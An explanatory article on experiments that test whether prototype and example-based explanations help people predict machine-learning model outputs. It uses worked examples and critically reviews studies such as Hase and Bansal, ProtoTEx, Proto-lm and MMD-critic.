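# Human simulation studies of prototype and example-based explanations

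## What it means to predict a model from examples

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by showing a person cases, usually from the model's training data. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might show three similar past applicants. For a model that classifies photographs of birds, it might show a few typical photographs of each species. Researchers have proposed many ways to choose and display such cases since the late 1990s, but for most of that time few of them tested whether the cases helped anyone. One way to test this is to ask people to predict the model's output. If the examples teach people something about the model, they should predict its output more accurately after seeing them.

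### Distances, neighbours and prototypes

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label film reviews positive or negative. Its makers train it on several thousand reviews whose correct labels they already know, then run it on new ones.

If the classifier is a neural network, it first turns the review into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes the label from that list. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the network turns the new review "Slow to start, but the last half hour is a joy" into (3, 4). The distance from that review to any other is the straight-line distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each position. Four training reviews might lie as follows.

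| Training review | True label | Representation | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Takes a while, then wins you over" | positive | (4, 4) | 1 |
| "Slow, and then slower" | negative | (3, 1) | 3 |
| "A delight from first frame to last" | positive | (6, 8) | 5 |
| "Slow to start, and the last half hour is a chore" | negative | (−5, −2) | 10 |

The nearest neighbour of an input is the stored case closest to it. In this table, the new review's nearest neighbour is "Takes a while, then wins you over", so a system that explains by nearest neighbours would show the two reviews together.

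A prototype is a case that represents a whole class or part of what a model responds to. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes it as the "quintessential" observation of a cluster, and its prototypes are always real items from the data. In other systems, a prototype is a learned point among the representations, which the designers tie to a training item so that they can show it. If "A delight from first frame to last" is the positive prototype and the "chore" review the negative one, a classifier that works by prototypes compares 5 with 10 and outputs "positive". Unlike neighbours, prototypes stay the same for every input, so they can summarise the model. However, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of these methods, points out that most procedures for choosing prototypes don't use the model, so they summarise the dataset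 instead.

The same worry applies to neighbours, because which examples count as neighbours depends on where the designers measure distance. Counting shared words would make the "chore" review the closest of the four, although the network places it furthest away. Readers would learn something about the reviews from such a neighbour but little about the network, so many methods measure distance in the network's representation.

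Another option is to weight the input's features by how much they matter to the model. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, do this by making many slightly altered copies of the input, collecting the model's output on each, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. They use the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight when searching for neighbours. Weights can change which case is closest. If the first number in the table counted four times as much as the second, "Takes a while, then wins you over" would move to a distance of 4 and "Slow, and then slower" would stay at 3, so a person looking at the screen would now see only the second review, which is negative.

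### Why researchers expected cases to help

Example-based explanation comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that Roger Schank and his students at Yale began in the early 1980s. A case-based system solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution, much as a mechanic recalls another car with the same rattle. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the work into four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Example-based explanation mostly borrows the retrieval step. The model makes the prediction, and a search finds similar cases to show as an explanation.

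Part of the appeal was psychological. Kim and colleagues cite field studies of experienced fire officers, who match a new fire to typical ones in which a certain action usually worked. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, compares the method to doctors citing case studies to support a planned treatment. His example is a tumour that a model classes as malignant because the model represents it as very similar to certain other tumours.

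Another argument for explaining with past cases was that they are evidence, because they really happened. Nugent and Cunningham quote the computer scientist David Leake, who wrote in 1996 that neural networks could not explain their decisions and that rule-based systems could only point to rules, which a user might not understand or accept. Nugent and Cunningham add that a case stays equally simple however complicated the model is, whereas a set of rules or a decision tree that imitates a complicated model must become complicated too or lose accuracy. In one 1998 study they cite, the imitation kept only 60% of the improvement that the more complex method had brought.

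*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes two groups that used similar cases to explain neural networks in 1999. Shin and Park paired a network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same data, using the network's feature weights to guide the search. Rich Caruana and colleagues took a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and looked for the past patients whose representations were closest to a new patient's. Caruana's group reported no trials with users. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and found 34 that paired a network with case-based explanation in this way. Under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing", they report that fewer than five of all the papers they examined had adequately tested whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

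Much of the early argument was about whether cases convince people, but a persuasive case can still teach people the wrong thing about how the model behaves. Nugent and Cunningham warn that a novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. They also report an objection by David McSherry, another researcher in the field, that some features of a similar case may count against the prediction, and that displaying the case alone doesn't show which ones. Someone who sees "Takes a while, then wins you over" beside the new review might conclude that slowness pushes this classifier toward "positive", when the classifier may have output "positive" despite the slowness.

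### Five things an experiment can measure

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes tests that need neither experts nor a real application. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different, desired output.

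Asking people to invent edits is slow, and their answers are hard to score. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore changed the second task so that the experimenters edit the input and the person predicts the model's output on the edited version. From here on, "counterfactual simulation" refers to this version of the task. Both tests measure fidelity, the share of trials on which the person's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

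Experiments on example-based explanations often measure other things. With the film reviews, the questions would look like this.

| Test | Sample question | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | "Which label will the model give this review?" | The model's label |
| Counterfactual simulation | "The model labelled this review positive. Which label will it give if 'joy' becomes 'chore'?" | The model's label for the edited review |
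| Error detection | "The model labelled this review positive. Is that right?" | Whether the model's label matches the true one |
| Decision accuracy | "Did the reviewer like the film?" | The true label |
| Rating | "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" | Nothing; the person's opinion is the result |

Hase and Bansal worded the rating question, which people answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a version in which people see two explanations and pick the better one.

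Forward simulation, decision accuracy and error detection can have different correct answers for the same example. Suppose a classifier labels the sarcastic review "Oh good, another two hours of car chases" positive because it contains the word "good". The correct answer is "positive" in forward simulation but "negative" under decision accuracy. In error detection, the correct answer is that the model is wrong, which anyone who recognises the sarcasm can tell without seeing an explanation. A person who knew exactly how the classifier worked but read English badly could predict its label and still miss the error.

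Error detection and decision accuracy are still reasonable goals. Doshi-Velez and Kim include better identification of errors among the practical goals an explanation might serve, though they also ask that the type of evaluation match the claim. A doctor who works with a diagnostic model, for example, probably cares more about the right diagnosis than about predicting the model's output. An experiment in which examples helped people choose the right diagnosis supports a claim about diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether those people could predict the model's output for the next patient.

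How well people feel they understand a model is also a poor guide to how well they can predict it. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual simulation test on GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using explanations that the model wrote in prose. They told their 28 participants to predict the model's answers regardless of their own beliefs. Once participants could read the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634.

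Forward simulation tests are limited because a person can predict a model's outputs well from a rough rule of thumb that has little to do with how the model computes them. Lipton describes a stricter sense of simulating a model, in which a person given the input and the model's parameters could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which no one does with a large neural network.

### What a fair simulation test controls for

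A person can score well on a simulation test for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment, which included a prototype classifier, to rule out several of these reasons.

The explained items must be different from the test items. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's original wording, a person may see the explanation of the same input whose output they have to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explanation and testing. Example-based explanations can easily cause this problem. If a prototype classifier outputs the class of the closest prototype, showing that prototype with its class reveals the answer. In the forward test, people should therefore study explained reviews first and predict on others. The counterfactual test already provides some separation, since the explanation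 is for the original review and the question is about the edited one.

The test also needs a baseline in which people see the same items without explanations. Reading sixteen reviews with the model's labels already teaches people a good deal, so only the improvement beyond that is due to the explanations. Hase and Bansal compared each person's prediction scores before and after receiving explanations. This comparison cannot rule out that rereading the same reviews helps by itself. A group that read them twice without explanations would show whether it does. When the explanations are examples, a fair comparison also gives the baseline group the same number of cases, chosen at random or by a rival method, because each labeled example is one more observation of the data or the model.

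Balancing by model correctness matters most for interpreting published results. Suppose the review classifier is right 80% of the time (Hase and Bansal's was right on 80.93% of its test reviews). Out of 100 reviews, a person who reads each one and answers with its true label matches the model on the 80 it got right and misses it on the 20 it got wrong. That person scores 80% in forward simulation without knowing anything about the model. If the experimenters instead choose 50 reviews that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

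An unbalanced test can also produce a false gain. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the test items and *t* the person's accuracy at judging the true label. With two classes, and if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, someone who always answers with their own judgement has a fidelity of

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *t*).

When *a* is 0.8, a person who judges 75% of reviews correctly reaches 65% fidelity. If the examples make that person better at judging reviews and *t* rises to 0.9, fidelity rises to 74%, even though the person has learned only about reviews, not about the model. When *a* is 0.5, fidelity is 50% whatever *t* is, so better judgment of reviews does not increase it.

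Even on a balanced test set, where the model is wrong on half the items, people can gain some advantage from answering for themselves, which researchers call belief projection. This is because some reviews are hard for people and models alike. A person who judges 95% of reviews correctly where the model is right, but only 75% where it is wrong, would match the model on 60% of a balanced set. The baseline accounts for this, since that person would score 60% before seeing any explanation. A balanced test also does not resemble ordinary use of the model, so its scores do not measure how often people would predict the model correctly in practice.

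Hase and Bansal went further and used equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so that answering "positive" every time also earns 50%. They required a prediction on every item too. If people may skip items, someone who answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right appears to score 90%, and a method that explains only a few narrow cases clearly will look better than it is.

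Another shortcut in the counterfactual test is to assume that the edit made no difference. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that each had an even chance of leaving the model's output unchanged. Hong and Roth's study shows how well this shortcut can work. When the edit only swapped one quantifier for another, such as "all" for "some", people correctly predicted the model's answer 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one.

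## Prototype classifiers tested on text and tables

In the balanced experiment described above, Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, one of which showed people a prototype. They adapted this idea from image recognition to text and tables. The text data consisted of 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a model labeled positive or negative. The table covered 15,682 people, and a model predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year.

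### How the classifier uses its prototypes

An ordinary neural classifier ends in a layer that multiplies the representation by a grid of weights to get a score for each class. Hase and Bansal took a trained network, removed that last layer and put a set of prototypes in its place, 40 for each class of film review and 20 for each income class. Each prototype is a point in the same space as the representations. For an input *x*, the network *g* computes the representation *g*(*x*), and each class *c* gets the score

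score(*c*) = max over the prototypes *p* of class *c* of exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *p*‖²).

The double bars mean straight-line distance. The exponential turns distance into similarity, which is 1 when the input sits exactly on a prototype and falls quickly towards 0 as the input moves away. Because of the maximum, each class's score depends only on its closest prototype, and the model outputs the class of the closest prototype overall. Hase and Bansal chose the maximum to keep the explanation short, though the image network they started from did not use it.

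Three reviews from the earlier table can serve as prototypes. "Takes a while, then wins you over" at (4, 4) and "A delight from first frame to last" at (6, 8) are positive, and "Slow, and then slower" at (3, 1) is negative. The new review at (3, 4) is 1 and 5 away from the positive prototypes and 3 away from the negative one. The positive class scores exp(−1), about 0.37, and the negative class scores exp(−9), about 0.0001. The model outputs "positive", with "Takes a while, then wins you over" as the explanation.

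The prototypes start at the centres of clusters that a standard clustering procedure finds in the training data. Training then adjusts them together with the rest of the network. The training objective favours correct labels, pushes each input away from the prototypes of the other class, and limits how much a prototype can affect any class but its own. The prototype model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, with 80.64% accuracy on film reviews, 0.3 points lower, and 81.90% on the income data, compared with 83.49%.

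Participants in the prototype group saw the score of the predicted class, the closest prototype, and up to six features of the input, each with a number for how much it mattered. To get the number for a word in a review, Hase and Bansal blanked the word out and measured how much the review's similarity to the prototype changed. An income record can't have a blank in it, so they averaged over plausible values for the missing entry, given the rest of the record. The numbers therefore show which words made the review resemble that prototype, while most importance scores show which words favoured a class. Hase and Bansal left out scores below a small threshold, so some explanations listed no words.

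### The before-and-after experiment

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal wanted that background because the explanations rely on probabilities and other quantities. The results may therefore not carry over to the general public. They trained the students in their method, removed two who did not pass a screening for understanding, and discarded the data of another who finished implausibly fast.

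Among the other four explanations, LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and lists the five most important features with their weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network will very probably give the same output. The decision boundary method shows a short series of edits to the input that ends in the opposite output. A composite display combined these three with a prototype.

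Hase and Bansal randomly assigned people to ten conditions, each pairing one of five methods with one of two datasets. Ten people returned for a second test with a new method and new data, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses, of which 1,103 were in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

In the forward test, people first studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs. Then, without those examples in view, they predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They next studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated their predictions on the same new inputs. The counterfactual test also had two rounds on the same items, and people saw an explanation of the original output beside each item only in the second round.

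A program made the edits. For each review, it generated 10,000 variants by replacing some words with others of similar meaning, then randomly picked one for which the model gave the output the experimenters needed. Some of the results were odd English, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write many of these sentences. They kept them because a model still produces an output for such inputs, and they wanted to test people on all of its behaviour.

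### A gain in counterfactual simulation only

The table gives the change in fidelity, in percentage points, from the first round of predictions to the second. The figure after each ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. Before seeing any explanations, people averaged 69.71% in the forward test and 63.13% in the counterfactual test.

| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
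|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

The prototype group gained 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation, the only gain in this table that reached the usual standard of significance (p = .032, meaning that a change this large would occur about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect). On a set of 32 items, that is about three more correct predictions. In forward simulation, the prototype group lost 2.64 points, which is less than one item (p = .566).

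Hase and Bansal also broke down the same responses by dataset, combining both kinds of test. On film reviews, the prototype group gained 3.68 points from a mean baseline of 62.67% (p = .421). On income records, it gained 1.68 points from 70.74% (p = .711). The only significant result in this breakdown was LIME's gain of 11.25 points on the income data.

Neither table shows how much prototypes helped people predict the model's output on an edited review, which is the most important result for text. The 9.53-point gain combines film reviews with income records, and the 3.68-point gain combines counterfactual with forward simulation. Hase and Bansal write that the prototype method did reliably well on counterfactual tests in both kinds of data, but they don't report a separate gain for each.

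The 9.53-point difference calls for caution, partly because it is one of ten comparisons in the table above. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to .005 here. The difference has a p-value of .032, so it doesn't meet the corrected threshold.

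The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from about 1 point to about 18, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. It comes from 192 responses, as many as six people would give by answering 32 items each. Hase and Bansal urge caution about the results because the intervals are so wide.

Repetition may explain part of the gain, since no group went through the items twice without explanations. All five groups improved in the second round of the counterfactual test, and the four without the stand-alone prototype display improved by 5.2 points on average. If repetition alone adds about 5 points, the prototypes added only about 4. Hase and Bansal did check for another possible artefact, the tendency of people with unusually low first scores to improve anyway. The largest gains came from groups whose first-round scores were close to or above the average.

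Even if the gain is real, the prototype may not have caused it. People also saw a class score and a list of important words, and either could have helped on its own. The class score shrinks as an input moves away from its closest prototype, so a participant who noticed a low score could reasonably guess that the input was near the border between classes and that an edit might change the predicted class. Testing a group that saw the scores and words without the prototype would show how much the prototype contributed.

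Prototypes are also hard to compare with the other methods because they explain the prototype model, whereas LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method explain the ordinary network. One model may be easier to predict than the other. To address this in the composite display, Hase and Bansal froze the layers taken from the ordinary network so that the prototypes would reflect it. That display raised counterfactual fidelity by 7.36 points (p = .122).

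The two tests may have given different results because people saw the prototype next to the input in the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained inputs. Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input, and some participants told them that it was hard to remember what they had learned.

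In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) redesigned the forward test to reduce this burden. Participants predicted whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, with one test review after every two training reviews. During training, they could also edit a review and watch the model's output change. Still, none of the explanations clearly improved forward simulation. For a simple linear model, participants who saw highlighted words matched the model on 54.5% of test reviews, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't. All the explanations were word highlights, however, so prototypes might still do better on a schedule like this.

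### One item that worked and one that failed

Hase and Bansal describe two film reviews from the counterfactual test. The model labelled the original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. It also labelled the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Before explanations, 3 of the 6 people in the prototype and LIME groups correctly predicted the model's label for the edited version, and afterwards 5 of 6 did.

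The prototype group saw this review as the closest match: "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The display listed "but" and "funny" as the important words. The two reviews share no subject matter, and the prototype doesn't contain the word "funny". Both make a complaint and then a concession, and the edited review kept that structure. A participant who noticed this had good reason to expect the same output.

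However, LIME led people to the same answer without showing them an example. It gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a small negative weight to "sucks", which the edit had replaced with a word of similar meaning. Since the prototype display also listed "funny", the words alone might have led people to that answer. Two more correct answers out of six are too few to show that either explanation helped.

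The second review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model labelled positive. The edit turned it into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the output changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 people predicted the change after seeing explanations, and no method improved on the first round. The prototype was a review that praised a first-time director for working around the sappier parts of the screenplay. None of the word scores reached the threshold, so the display did not show what the two reviews had in common.

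Part of the trouble is that a display with a single prototype doesn't show how close the input is to prototypes of the other class. The output changes when an edit brings the input closer to one of those than to any prototype of its own class. In the worked example, suppose an edit moves the new review from (3, 4) to (3, 2). Its squared distance becomes 5 to "Takes a while, then wins you over" and 1 to "Slow, and then slower". The positive score falls to about 0.007, the negative score rises to 0.37, and the output flips. Someone who had seen only the positive prototype and its score of 0.37 would not have known that a negative prototype was nearby. Hase and Bansal draw a related lesson from the two items, that better explanations would separate the features a model needs for its output from those that merely suffice, and would show how an example resembles the input.

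### Ratings and results

Prototypes produced the largest gain in counterfactual simulation but got middling to poor scores on the 7-point rating question. On film reviews they scored 4.45, behind LIME at 4.78 and the composite display at 4.47. On income records they scored 4.20, the lowest of the five methods, while LIME scored 5.36.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people were more likely to predict correctly on items whose explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction (640 responses). For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3 points (515 responses). Both ranges include zero. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove ratings are useless, since the data also fit a small positive link. However, nobody could use these ratings to identify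 the explanations that worked.

### Propaganda sentences and random examples

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, chose a task that is hard for non-experts, unlike telling a good review from a bad one, which most people can do without help. They hoped that similar training examples would give non-experts an intuitive sense of how the model decides. Their classifier reads single sentences from news articles and labels them as propaganda or not. They trained and tested it on 21,230 sentences, 35.2% of which contained propaganda.

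The classifier, ProtoTEx, adds 20 prototypes to BART-large, a pretrained language model, and computes its output from the input's distances to all 20, not just the nearest. Nineteen represent propaganda and one represents everything else. Das and colleagues chose this split because ordinary sentences have little in common except the absence of propaganda. ProtoTEx classified about as well as plain BART-large, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and false detections) of 0.75 averaged over the two classes.

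A prototype's usefulness to readers depends on the training sentences that represent it. In an early version of ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues found that the five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100, so readers would have seen the same few examples for nearly every prototype. Rescaling the distances raised the number of different sentences to 88.

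They ran two tests with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 540 responses in all. Both tests used 20 sentences, balanced like Hase and Bansal's items, and participants knew that the model was wrong half the time. The explanation for each sentence consisted of five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that most influenced the output.

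In the forward simulation test, people predicted the model's output on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" propaganda, with "I have no idea" in the middle. People who saw the ProtoTEx examples were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for people who saw five random training sentences. Random guessing would be right 40% of the time, because two of the five options count as correct.

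Das and colleagues do not report a significance test for this difference or the number of responses in each group. All of their percentages for this test fit groups of 60. With groups of that size, the difference would be 30 correct answers versus 26, and a standard test gives p of about .46. Even if all 540 responses came from this comparison, with 270 in each group, p would be about .12. Repeated answers from the same people would weaken the evidence further.

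The accuracy gap between ProtoTEx and random examples also disappears when "no idea" answers are excluded. ProtoTEx examples made people more willing to answer, as they chose "no idea" 8% of the time, compared with 23.3% with random examples. When people did answer, they were right about 54% of the time with ProtoTEx examples and about 56% with random examples.

Both figures are close to the 50% that people would get on a balanced set by ignoring the model and judging each sentence themselves. People were right 57% of the time when the model was right and 43% when it was wrong, which is consistent with that approach.

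The design of the explanation may have made the task harder. Nineteen of the 20 prototypes stood for propaganda, so any five had to include at least four of these. People therefore saw mostly propaganda even beside sentences that the model labelled as clean.

Das and colleagues report in their abstract that prototypes help non-experts recognise propaganda. This finding comes from the other test, which measured decision accuracy. People identified the true label 59% of the time with no examples and 44% of the time with random ones. The effect of the ProtoTEx examples depended on how often the model was right, which Das and colleagues varied by resampling the responses afterwards. When the model was right half the time, as in the actual test, people did better with ProtoTEx examples than with random ones but worse than with none. If people also saw the model's prediction, their accuracy was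 26% when the model was always wrong, 67% when it was right three times in four, and 84% when it was always right. This pattern suggests that people were following the model whether it was right or wrong.

### Later tests on fine-tuned language models

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) report far higher scores in *Proto-lm*. They added a layer of prototypes to several language models and trained them on standard tasks, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Three Mechanical Turk workers saw 50 examples from each task and predicted the model's output. With the five closest prototypes beside each example, they matched the model 90.0% of the time on SST-2 and 92.0% on QNLI, compared with 42.3% and 48.7% with random prototypes.

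Xie and colleagues print a sample question in which the reader has to predict the model's decision on a review that calls a film the best Korean one of 2002. Below it are five matched reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive. The closest prototypes will usually have the label the model will output, so a participant can copy it without reading any of the reviews. The random prototypes were also labeled, but their labels could be positive or negative, so a participant who relied on them would do no better than chance.

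The test items weren't balanced, and Xie and colleagues used their best models, which were 97.0% accurate on SST-2 and 94.6% accurate on QNLI. A participant who ignored the prototypes and always gave the true label would have matched the model on about 97% and 95% of typical items, which is higher than the prototype group scored.

Xie and colleagues also compared prototypes with three methods that highlight important words, and prototypes scored higher than all three. LIME came closest on SST-2, at 87.3%, about four answers in 150 behind prototypes. But the groups seem to have answered different questions. In the sample questionnaires, the highlighting groups had to identify the sentiment of the review, while the prototype group had to identify the model's decision. The highlighting groups' task was therefore closer to a test of decision accuracy.

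An earlier survey on text prototypes avoided the leak by asking people which prototype the model had matched to a given sentence. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) built ProtoryNet, a classifier that matches each sentence of a review to a single prototype sentence, such as "Food was terrible", and feeds the sequence of matches into a second network that produces the label. They pruned its prototypes from 200 to about 15 or 20, few enough for a person to read them all. The 111 survey participants chose from the matched prototype, two random alternatives and "None of the above". Participants did better with ProtoryNet than with an older classifier whose prototypes are whole documents. They also found the task easier with ProtoryNet and were better at spotting the badly matched prototype behind a wrong output.

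People who pick the right match can predict one step of the model's computation, but the label depends on what the second network does with the sequence. When Hong and colleagues replaced that network with an average of the matched prototypes' sentiments, accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 91.4% to 60.2%. The average and the full model must therefore disagree on at least 31% of the reviews, so a reader who knew every match and averaged the sentiments would predict the model's label at most 69% of the time.

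Other researchers have since run forward simulation tests on text with different kinds of explanation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants saw how much each of several automatically discovered concepts had contributed to an output. The test used 20 beer reviews and 20 news items, chosen so that every model was right on 80% to 90% of them. As with Proto-lm, a participant could therefore score well by giving the true label.

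### Prototypes for larger language models

Recent work has extended prototypes to much larger models, but the main evaluations have been automatic. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) train a small prototype model to imitate models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and explain their classifications. The small model compares each sentence of a text with the prototypes and adds up the results. In their hotel example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype, which has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

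The small imitation model matched the large models' outputs 89.58% of the time on average. In a simulation test, a person who learned the small model perfectly and always gave its answer would therefore still be wrong about the large model on about one text in ten. Wei and colleagues argue that whole sentences are easier for people to understand than highlighted words, and they support the claim with worked examples. They measure faithfulness by removing or inserting sentences and recording how the output changes, which requires no participants.

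Hong and Roth's test on GPT-4 did have human participants, but its explanations were in prose, so it gives no evidence about examples.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds prototypes into the language model itself. Its PRISM models, trained in sizes up to 1.6 billion parameters, pass every next-word prediction through a layer of prototypes. The model compares its current representation with all the prototypes and keeps the few most similar. Each one adds a fixed pattern of support for certain words, scaled by its similarity, and a leftover term covers whatever the prototypes miss. On standard benchmarks, the models matched ordinary ones of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points on average.

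A PRISM prototype is a less direct example than those in the earlier classifiers because it does not correspond to one training text. Ley and colleagues treat it as the centre of a neighbourhood of similar contexts, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short name and description for it. A person who tried to predict PRISM's output from its prototypes would rely partly on these descriptions, so their score might reflect the descriptions as much as the prototypes.

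Forward simulation would also be much harder than with two classes, because the output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Ley and colleagues come closest to a counterfactual test when they remove prototypes. They used a keyword filter to pick out 86 of the 16,384 prototypes as supporting sexual vocabulary, then suppressed them while the model wrote. Over 50,000 pairs of texts, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the writing stayed the same. The words that a prototype supports were therefore a good guide to what would happen without it. But a keyword filter chose the prototypes and a language model scored the texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person reading the same prototypes could have predicted the change.

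## Choosing which examples to show

A prototype classifier learns its examples during training, while other methods start from a finished dataset or model and choose a few cases to show. A person will look at perhaps four photographs or a dozen recipes out of many thousands, so the selection rule largely determines what they can learn.

### Prototypes for clusters of recipes

The Bayesian Case Model works on data without labels. It sorts items into clusters, picks one real item from each cluster as its prototype, and marks the prototype's important features. When Kim and colleagues ran it on a collection of recipes, it formed a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the important features.

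The model treats each item as a mix of parts copied from prototypes. Every possible value of a feature has a weight λ, but if the feature is important to the cluster, the prototype's value gets the larger weight λ(1 + *c*). In one demonstration, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and *c* to 50. Suppose colour can be red, blue or yellow and the prototype is red. If colour is important, the weights are 51, 1 and 1, and about 96% of the cluster should be red. If colour is unimportant, all three weights are 1 and each colour should make up a third of the cluster.

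The best prototype is the item that makes the cluster's contents most probable. Prototypes, important features and cluster membership depend on one another, so the program starts from a random guess and repeatedly revises each in turn.

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each question gave a recipe's ingredients, without its name or instructions, and asked which of four to six clusters it belonged to. In half of the 16 questions, people saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. In the other half, they saw an equally long list of each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes a cluster by the probability of each ingredient. People chose correctly 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with lists. They took about 32 seconds per question with either display. They did not prefer one to the other, so they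 seem not to have noticed that prototypes helped.

This test resembles forward simulation, because the correct answer was the cluster the model had chosen. But two people had also labelled every recipe by hand, and their labels always matched the model's. In the formula for unbalanced tests, *a* was therefore 1, and fidelity was a person's accuracy at recognising the type of dish. Someone who saw chili powder and tomato and thought of chili would have scored a point without learning anything about how the model forms clusters.

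The display also left out the important features, so the result concerns the prototypes alone. Treating all 384 answers as independent gives the reported test statistic, 12.15, but each person gave 16 of those answers. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value (far below .001) implies.

### Adding the cases that prototypes miss

People tend to over-generalise from typical cases, so Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed showing prototypes together with "criticisms", items that the prototypes represent badly. For photographs of dog breeds, their method, MMD-critic, chose criticisms that included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion and in costumes.

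MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It uses a similarity score *k* between two items, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For *n* items and a set *S* of *m* prototypes, MMD-critic looks for the set with the highest value of

*J*(*S*) = (2/*nm*) × Σ *k*(item, prototype) − (1/*m*²) × Σ *k*(prototype, prototype).

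The first sum runs over every pair of an item and a prototype, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many items. The second runs over every pair of prototypes, including each prototype paired with itself, so it penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

Suppose there are four reviews. Three have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0 to the rest. If the method picks one prototype, any of the three similar reviews scores (2/4)(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) − 1 = 0.4. The fourth scores (2/4)(1) − 1 = −0.5, so the prototype will be one of the three.

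To find criticisms, MMD-critic computes a gap for each remaining item, which is its average similarity to all the items minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The odd review has a gap of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and the other two each have a gap of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The method picks the item whose gap is largest in absolute value, so the odd review becomes the criticism. When it picks several criticisms, an extra term favours ones that differ from one another.

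Trying every possible set would take too long, so MMD-critic adds one item at a time, always the one that raises *J* most. If the similarity scores meet certain conditions, the resulting set has at least 63% of the best possible value of *J*.

Like most methods for choosing prototypes, MMD-critic does not use a classifier's output, although Kim and colleagues measured similarity between the dog photographs using representations from a trained network. Kim's slides on the work list model-dependent similarity scores as one idea for future research.

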